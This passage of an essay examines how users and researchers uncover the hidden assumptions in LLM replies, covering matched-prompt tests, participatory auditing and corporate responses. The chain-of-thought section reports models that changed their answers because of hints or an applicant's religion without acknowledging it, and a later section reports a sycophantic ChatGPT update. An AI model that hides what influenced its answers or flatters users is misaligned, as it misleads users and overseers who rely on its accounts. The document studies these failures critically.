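Users could improve this process by adding their complaints to the list of things to test, since an LLM that reads application forms may never suggest the detail that bothers a particular group of people. They could also check whether the altered applications are believable. The system sometimes produced unlikely combinations, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia. If a model reacts to the strangeness of a combination, researchers may wrongly attribute the effect to religion.

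### What a matched-prompt test cannot settle

The test with the two ages can confirm a pattern but not identify its cause, because the training data, the raters' preferences and the developer's instructions could each produce the same counts.

"I'm 68" may affect the reply because it suggests age, retirement or a particular generation. Further pairs of prompts, such as "I'm retired" and "I'm working", could narrow this down. The researcher should also check the length of the replies. If the older user gets longer replies in general, they have more room for explanations, and the assumption may be about how much detail she wants.

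Comparing two prompts also misses any assumption that both sets of replies share. If every reply assumes the user owns a computer, the comparison will show no difference between the ages for that assumption. The researcher would need to count how often that assumption appears and ask users without a computer whether the advice works for them.

A confirmed pattern may still suit some users, and another 68-year-old might welcome the explanation. The counts give the developer a reason to take the engineer's complaint seriously, but they don't replace her account of why the reply didn't suit her.

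Finally, failing to reproduce a complaint doesn't prove the user was wrong. Researchers often run large tests through a programming interface, where the model may not receive the same instructions or stored memories as in the consumer product. The engineer's assistant may have had access to a stored conversation in which she asked what a password manager was. Before dismissing her report, the researcher should at least repeat the test in the product she used, ideally with her settings.

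### Is a model's account of its own assumptions evidence?

Asking the assistant what it had assumed would be much easier. Its answer is usually fluent and often sounds reasonable, but it may not reflect what influenced the reply. Researchers have tested for this mismatch mainly in chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that many models produce before their final answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included an answer suggested by the user and a visual pattern that pointed to one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Across the models, the rate was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints based on a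 user's suggestion.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. This may be true, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword search does not show whether an acknowledgment was suppressed or left out for brevity. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will often miss the acknowledgment.

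The exact percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a user's suggestion, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance.

The loan decisions show the same problem without an artificial hint. When the sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses. In the example Arcuschin and colleagues describe, it called an applicant's level of debt an insurmountable concern in one version and said that good credit outweighed the same debt in the other. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that religion played a part. But models often cited such attributes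 openly, which was the usual reason an attribute in the study's tables did not count as a hidden bias for a particular model.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful to how it reached an answer even when it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. Its experiments added a hint to each question, a sentence attributing an answer to a Stanford professor, and examined the cases where a model switched to that answer. The paper also warns that a model may mention a hint that had no influence, so searching the reasoning for certain words can both wrongly flag it as unfaithful and suggest influence that wasn't there. The experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, if a model can mention a hint that had no influence, its admission of an assumption during joint examination doesn't prove that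 the assumption affected its answer.

Hidden assumptions are probably harder for a model to report than hints. A hint is a sentence in the prompt, so the model's reasoning can refer to it. The assumption that a household has a monthly salary may come from patterns across many training texts, which leaves nothing in the prompt to refer to.

When the retired engineer asks what the assistant assumed about her, it may reply that it thought she was unfamiliar with cloud storage. Anyone could have guessed that from the original answer. A simple control is to give the same conversation to a different model and ask what the assistant had assumed. If the two accounts match, the assistant's account may contain nothing that a reader couldn't infer from the text.

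Such an account can still be useful as a list of ideas to test, since it may include an assumption that the user and the researcher share and would not have thought of. The user should write down her own objections first, so that the model's list doesn't decide what she looks for. The researcher can then test an item from the list with matched prompts. A statement that the model made no assumptions about the user's age deserves much less weight, because models in these experiments often failed to mention things that had changed their answers.

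### Can a better display help people notice?

If people overlook problems because a reply reads smoothly, a different layout might slow them down or direct their attention. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with solutions to school maths problems. They analysed results from 125 students, mostly undergraduates, each randomly assigned one of four displays. Each student checked ten solutions and identified the faulty step in any they judged incorrect.

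| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text shown one step at a time, with coloured highlights | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Steps written like computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| A diagram connecting the numbers and calculations | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than ordinary text, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Students also worked slightly faster with them, averaging 57.9 seconds per problem with the diagram and 64.7 seconds with text, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

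The results for correct verdicts are less impressive than they look, because nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. Someone who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any display. A display could therefore raise scores by making people more suspicious, without helping them tell good reasoning from bad. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test would have needed 18 problems, which they thought would tire participants. The figures for identifying the faulty step are better evidence, since general suspicion would not help a student choose the right step.

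The paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for correct verdicts, faulty steps and response times. Three different measurements are very unlikely to produce identical values, so at least two of these results are probably mistakes. The separate comparisons between displays may still be right, but other researchers should check them against the data before relying on them.

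Even if the benefit is real, it may not extend to hidden assumptions. A maths solution has a correct answer, and students could find the planted errors by comparing the steps with the problem. One of the nine error types, a missing step, is perhaps the closest to something left unstated. The study found no significant difference between the displays for that or any other single type, although it had much less data for each one.

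The Glasgow workshops are only slightly more encouraging. In the third task, details about each page helped participants recognise patterns of bias, but participants could do little about those patterns. One compared the filters to "adding tape" to a problem that had started much earlier. The fourth task went back to the plain display, so the workshops didn't test whether the extra details would have exposed the planted biography.

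The diagram in the maths study suggests a more direct way to reveal assumptions. It linked each calculation to the numbers it used, so a reader could trace a value back to the original problem. A similar diagram for advice could separate the facts the user supplied from those the system added. In a family budget, the rent might link to a sentence in the user's message, while a car loan the system had assumed would have no link. This would work only if the links were reliable. If the same LLM wrote the advice and drew the links, it could connect the car loan to an unrelated remark, making the assumption look better supported than it would without the diagram.

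A fair test would give people advice written for someone in their situation, with and without the links. About half the replies should contain an assumption that doesn't fit the reader, and the rest should suit the reader. The researchers could then count how many bad assumptions people caught and how often they objected to good advice.

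## Do the findings change the system, and who benefits?

Even a finding that passes every check may change nothing, because the people who made it usually can't alter the system. Suppose the market trader in Nairobi and a researcher have established that the family budgets an assistant writes nearly always start with a monthly salary. Someone at a company still has to receive their report, understand it, and have the authority and a reason to act on it.

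Who benefits also depends on which company acts on the findings. A business that runs a budgeting app could instruct the model to ask how often income arrives, but this would help only its customers. The model's developer could help everyone who uses the model by changing its training. However, the research institute Data & Society (2023) argues that user input rarely enters product development until it is too late to make substantial changes to models or their data.

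### What happens to a report inside a company

In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2022), 12 practitioners at nine technology companies described this stage. All of them had already involved users in testing AI products, through methods ranging from individual sessions to crowdsourcing. Three did this on their own initiative, outside their official roles.

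After the interviews, 11 of the interviewees helped improve a template for a user's audit report and two diagrams of how an audit might run. In one diagram, the developers chose the system, the testers and the tasks. In the other, users ran the audit and the company saw only the results. The researchers made both deliberately extreme to start a discussion about how much control each side should have.

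Recruiting users for audits was difficult. Six practitioners relied heavily on personal networks or existing relationships with users, so they struggled to reach groups they didn't already know. One American company with few Asian employees had difficulty finding Japanese and Korean users to judge labels for the sea between their countries, whose name the two countries dispute. Another team tried to list the combinations of identities it should include, but ended up with "a billion different categories". A team that recruited through its own contacts in Nairobi would probably reach bank clerks before market traders.

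All 12 practitioners paid their testers. Paying them was fairly simple when the company set the tasks, but harder when users explored freely, because nobody knew whether to pay for time, conversation or ideas. One team dropped the idea of paying for feedback of sufficient quantity and quality because it could not define either. Another awarded stars and kept a leader board that took account of how many other testers endorsed a person's feedback. Endorsements are a poor guide to hidden assumptions, because few testers will endorse an objection that depends on one person's unusual circumstances.

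The reports were also hard to combine. In ordinary crowdsourcing, a company may discard the answers of someone who keeps contradicting the majority. One practitioner pointed out that in an audit this person may be the only one who has noticed a problem. Yet all 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to present to colleagues and managers. When one of them offered "a complex story" in place of the percentage of users who disliked a recommendation, a product manager called this distracting and counterproductive. Another, however, found that users' bad experiences persuaded business owners far better than graphs did. The trader's report would therefore be safest if it included both her explanation of why a monthly sum is useless to her and a count of how often the assumption appears.

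Eight practitioners said that companies put some users' problems ahead of others', so even a clear report may not lead to a change. One expected their business team to act on a concern from researchers at a major institute before one from a single user at a community college. Another said that business teams sometimes ignored reports from outside the product's target audience. A third described a vicious circle in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve studies with a new community, but no such evidence existed because the company had never counted these people as users. A company could easily fail to act on the trader's finding for reasons like these, even if everyone who read it agreed with her.

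Six practitioners worried about bad publicity. At one company, users had searched for the worst outputs they could get and turned them into a story for social media without reporting them. A practitioner at another company thought an audit report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". That preference is understandable, but it would leave users with no way to pressure the company if it did nothing.

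The people Deng and colleagues interviewed all worked in the United States and cared strongly about harmful AI behaviour, and most worked for large companies, so other companies may well do less. The interviews also took place before LLM assistants were in everyday use, and procedures may have changed since then.

### Documented changes

One of the 12 practitioners described a change that began with users. Their team was building a model to predict who might donate to a client institution, using a database of past donors the practitioner called "full of rich white people". The team seems to have assumed at first that future donors would resemble the recorded ones. It then talked to earlier donors from minority backgrounds who were missing from the database, and as a result changed how it defined the problem and developed its models.

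This is the practitioner's own account, with no measurements from before and after the change. It also shows that the people who supply a finding may not benefit most from it, since the institution could hope for more donations while the donors could expect more requests for money.

Other changes followed public pressure. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collects 96 documented cases of people responding to harm from algorithms, including Twitter's retreat from automatic cropping. In another case, protests over A-level results, which British school leavers use to apply to university, led the authorities to replace grades calculated by an algorithm with grades from teachers. Uber and Lyft drivers who considered their fares too low switched off their apps together, and fares rose. The pricing software assumed that drivers with their apps off were unavailable,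 and the drivers exploited this faulty assumption rather than reporting it.

DeVrio and colleagues distinguish people who protect themselves within a system from people who put pressure on its owners. Self-protection has limits. Booking.com's guests, for example, could not rate a hotel below the site's minimum score. According to the paper, wider change often comes from pressure. However, the researchers did not try to rate how well each response worked, and their cases came largely from published accounts, so successes are probably overrepresented. Gains can also be short-lived. Elon Musk, for example, disbanded Twitter's AI ethics team after he bought the company.

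In a more recent case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. It began to withdraw the update three days later, after users had shared examples online. OpenAI later explained that its tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users' ratings therefore contributed to a problem that their explained objections later helped to end. But a great many people could see this fault, and far fewer would share screenshots of a budget that fails market traders.

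The recent studies of joint examination mostly end before a developer has to decide whether to act on the findings. Practitioners judged WeAudit's reports in interviews, the Glasgow workshops used a search engine the researchers had built, and the auditing tool for teachers in Hawai'i is still a design. They can show that users find problems, but not whether a company would fix them.

### The criticism that participation lacks power

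In 1969 the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein wrote that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Critics of participatory AI make much the same objection. They accept that people outside a company know things that developers don't, but argue that developers often collect this knowledge and still make all the decisions themselves.

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) compared nine traditions of participation, from union-backed design to theories of democracy. They derived four questions to ask about any project and four degrees of influence participants might have. An organisation can consult people, include them in discussing options it has already defined, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the process. They then applied this framework to 80 papers that described designing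 an AI system with participatory methods.

| Question | How a company might merely consult people about a budgeting assistant | What the 80 papers described |
|---|---|---|
| Why is participation needed? | To make the budgets easier to use | All aimed to improve the user's experience, and 8 involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose |
| What is on the table? | The wording and layout | All let people influence the interface, and 8 let them influence the model |
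| Who is involved? | People the company picks | Project leaders chose the participants in 74 |
| What form does it take? | One interview or survey | 68 collected preferences or values, and 57 of these met participants only once |

If market traders owned the process, they would decide whether they wanted a budgeting assistant at all, what it should do and whom else to ask. None of the 80 projects let participants reject AI. This is partly due to how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers, since a community that turned down an AI system might never appear in a paper about designing one. The other figures don't have this selection problem, and they support the critics.

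The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had worked on these projects. Many had wanted to give participants more influence but were limited by deadlines, short-term funding and senior managers' targets. Some had used substitutes for the people affected, such as colleagues from a similar background or a model trained on people's stated preferences. Substitutes save time, but they are a particular risk when the aim is to find hidden assumptions, because they may share them. For example, a colleague in Nairobi who speaks for local families may have a monthly salary and so overlook an assumption that the families have one too.

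One interviewee said that limited participation often meant two hours but was "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing if it exploits participants, strengthens existing hierarchies or replaces something more substantial.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the misleading use of participatory exercises "participation-washing". Their example is cities that require public workshops before approving a building project. The workshop can become a performance in which experts hear residents' needs and then ignore them, while the developer can still claim to have consulted the public.

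Their other main objection is that software companies want to sell a product in new places without a matching rise in costs, but participation depends on local circumstances and has to start again in each place. A company could run excellent sessions with traders in Nairobi and then sell the assistant in Lima without speaking to anyone there. It could still accurately claim to have designed the product with users, but that would mean little to a trader in Lima.

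Communities that run their own projects may still lose control of the results. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) discuss Masakhane, an online community in which over 400 people from more than 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. Members moved freely between roles, voted on meeting agendas and produced benchmarks for translation from English into 39 languages. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more data and computing power could use this work to improve their own products without supporting the people who speak the languages, but they don't report that this has happened.

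A later review suggests that these problems persist even when researchers have good intentions. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) examined 26 papers, published between 2019 and mid-2025, that combined participatory AI with a concern for social justice. Few participants came from organisations led by their own communities, although such organisations are better placed than individuals to refuse or negotiate a proposal. Only eight papers included a statement about how the researchers' backgrounds and positions might have affected the work.

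The review also found that 18 papers focused on defining the problem at the start of a project, and only four on what happens once a system is in use, when people can examine its everyday outputs. These counts are weak evidence about participatory AI in general, because the search required the word "justice" in the abstract and several of the 26 papers are theoretical. One is a later version of the paper by Sloane and colleagues. Within this small field, though, the researchers who care most about power have rarely studied it at the stage where joint examination happens.

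Lupetti and colleagues ask what happens to a community when the researchers leave, and recommend long-term alliances with local organisations and activists. They cite a project on "smart" streetlights in San Diego, where residents had formed a coalition to demand a say in the city's technology. One of the researchers sat on its steering committee. The coalition valued the project's mock-ups more as a way to show people what was wrong with the city's use of data than as designs, and could keep using them after the study.

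### Replies to the criticism

The interviewee who settled for two hours has a good argument if the aim is to find errors. A short conversation with the right person can reveal an assumption that a team would never have questioned, as the conversations with donors did. But the team that spoke with donors already suspected a bias in its data and could redesign the model. With a less willing team, the same conversations could have produced the same insight but no change. Limited consultation can therefore detect problems well without giving participants any power. A company that has interviewed 20 people and corrected two faults can reasonably say so, but it shouldn't claim that the community designed the product.

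Another reply is to pay people. Sloane and colleagues point out that users already improve AI systems through unpaid work, such as classifying pictures to prove that they are human. They want companies to ask for consent, offer alternatives and compensate those who agree. Paying people for their work is fair, but it doesn't give them influence. Birhane and colleagues describe how researchers used over 49,000 workers in 167 countries to check the images in ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million pictures for training and testing AI. The workers were paid through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, but this gave them no say in what the collection contained or how others would use it.

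Money affects who can take part. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, practitioners and advocates. One participant said that monthly meetings with community members would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. A market trader who attends a three-hour workshop also loses three hours of sales, so a standard research fee may not cover her costs.

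Some burdens on participants are harder to compensate for. People who have experienced discrimination are often good at recognising it in an output, so auditors may repeatedly ask them to look at material that insults them. Deng and colleagues compare this with the work of content moderators, who can suffer lasting psychological harm. A company can reduce the burden by acting on the reports it already has before it asks for more.

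Giving people the right to make decisions addresses the criticism more directly. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. According to Birhane and colleagues, the community then refused to share the recordings with companies. Under its rules, Māori people must carry out any project that uses the data, and the project must directly benefit Māori people.

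The community had this power because it controlled something that developers needed before they could build a system. People who examine the outputs of a finished chatbot have no such control, and the product can stay on sale without their agreement. Mushkani and colleagues propose giving communities a veto at several points in an AI system's development. This would give communities more power, but the proposal is untested, and a company would have to grant the veto or a law would have to require it. Somebody would also have to decide who may use it, since a veto held by Nairobi's bank clerks would not help the city's market traders.

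Users can publish their findings without the company's permission, and wide publicity can make a problem hard to ignore, as it did with Twitter's cropping. Deng and colleagues suggest a compromise from computer security, where a researcher reports a flaw privately and may publish it if the company hasn't fixed it by an agreed date. This gives the company time and leaves the user some leverage. It may work less well for assumptions, because a company that accepts that a security flaw is real will usually agree that it needs fixing, but it may defend assuming a monthly salary as a sensible default.

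A deadline before publication is also not much of a threat if few people will read what the user publishes. The 2019 complaint about cropped pictures of women, for example, never received attention.

A finding can be useful even if no developer acts on it. Data & Society cites the Invisible Institute, where community members helped label poorly organised records of police violence and turned them into a resource for holding institutions to account. Others could use this evidence without the police adopting it first. Similarly, a traders' association could publish a warning about AI budgets, with a better template, while it waits for a company to respond.

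### When users want different things

If the company changed its assistant to assume daily income, the trader would get a better budget but the bank clerk would get a worse one, so finding the assumption doesn't settle what the system should do.

Asking every user how they are paid would suit both those paid monthly and those with irregular incomes, but it takes everyone's time. Suppose that users with irregular incomes spend ten minutes correcting a default that assumes monthly pay, while answering the question takes each user half a minute. If 20% of users have irregular incomes, the default takes up an average of two minutes per user, so asking is better. If only 2% do, the average is 0.2 minutes, so asking is worse.

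These figures are invented, and the average doesn't show who loses time. In the second case, a few people lose ten minutes each so that everyone else can save thirty seconds. The same few may well also have to correct the assistant's advice on loans, rent and tax. A company could reasonably decide to ask the question anyway. It could also have the assistant state at the top of the budget that it assumes a monthly salary and offer a version for irregular income. This would take the clerk almost no time, but it would help the trader only if they noticed the line.

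Such solutions work because two people can have different budgets, but they fail when many people have to share one result. Perspective's users disagreed about whether a slur was acceptable, and a website can't both publish a comment and remove it. Naming the sea between Japan and Korea raises a similar problem. A company could show each country the name it prefers, which would avoid complaints but make each name look undisputed to the people who already use it. Printing both names would acknowledge the dispute but might annoy both sides. Further sessions in Tokyo and Seoul would document the disagreement in more detail but wouldn't end it.

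Somebody then has to choose a procedure for deciding, and Delgado and colleagues describe two traditions that could supply one. In social choice theory, people rank a set of options and their rankings are combined mathematically. In deliberation theory, a small group meets to hear arguments and reconsider their views. Voting is quicker, but a vote among all the assistant's users would probably keep the monthly salary, and the options on the ballot may omit what a minority wants.

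Discussion or reflection can change what people want. One of the 12 interviewees had worked on an AI system for allocating resources, in which participants compared pairs of options. Some first favoured whatever brought resources closer to them, then started to wonder whether poverty and other people's needs should count too. A survey on the first day would have recorded only their first opinion. But discussion favours people with time and confidence, and one practitioner told Deng and colleagues that audits run by users could further marginalise some groups.

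Neither procedure gives a company the right to decide everything. Birhane and colleagues argue that some matters belong to democratic institutions, because citizens can hold those institutions to account but not workshop organisers. A company and its users can reasonably decide together how a household budget should begin. But if a government wants to use the same model to judge who is poor enough for state support, the assumption about monthly income becomes a question of public policy, and approval from invited users would not be enough.
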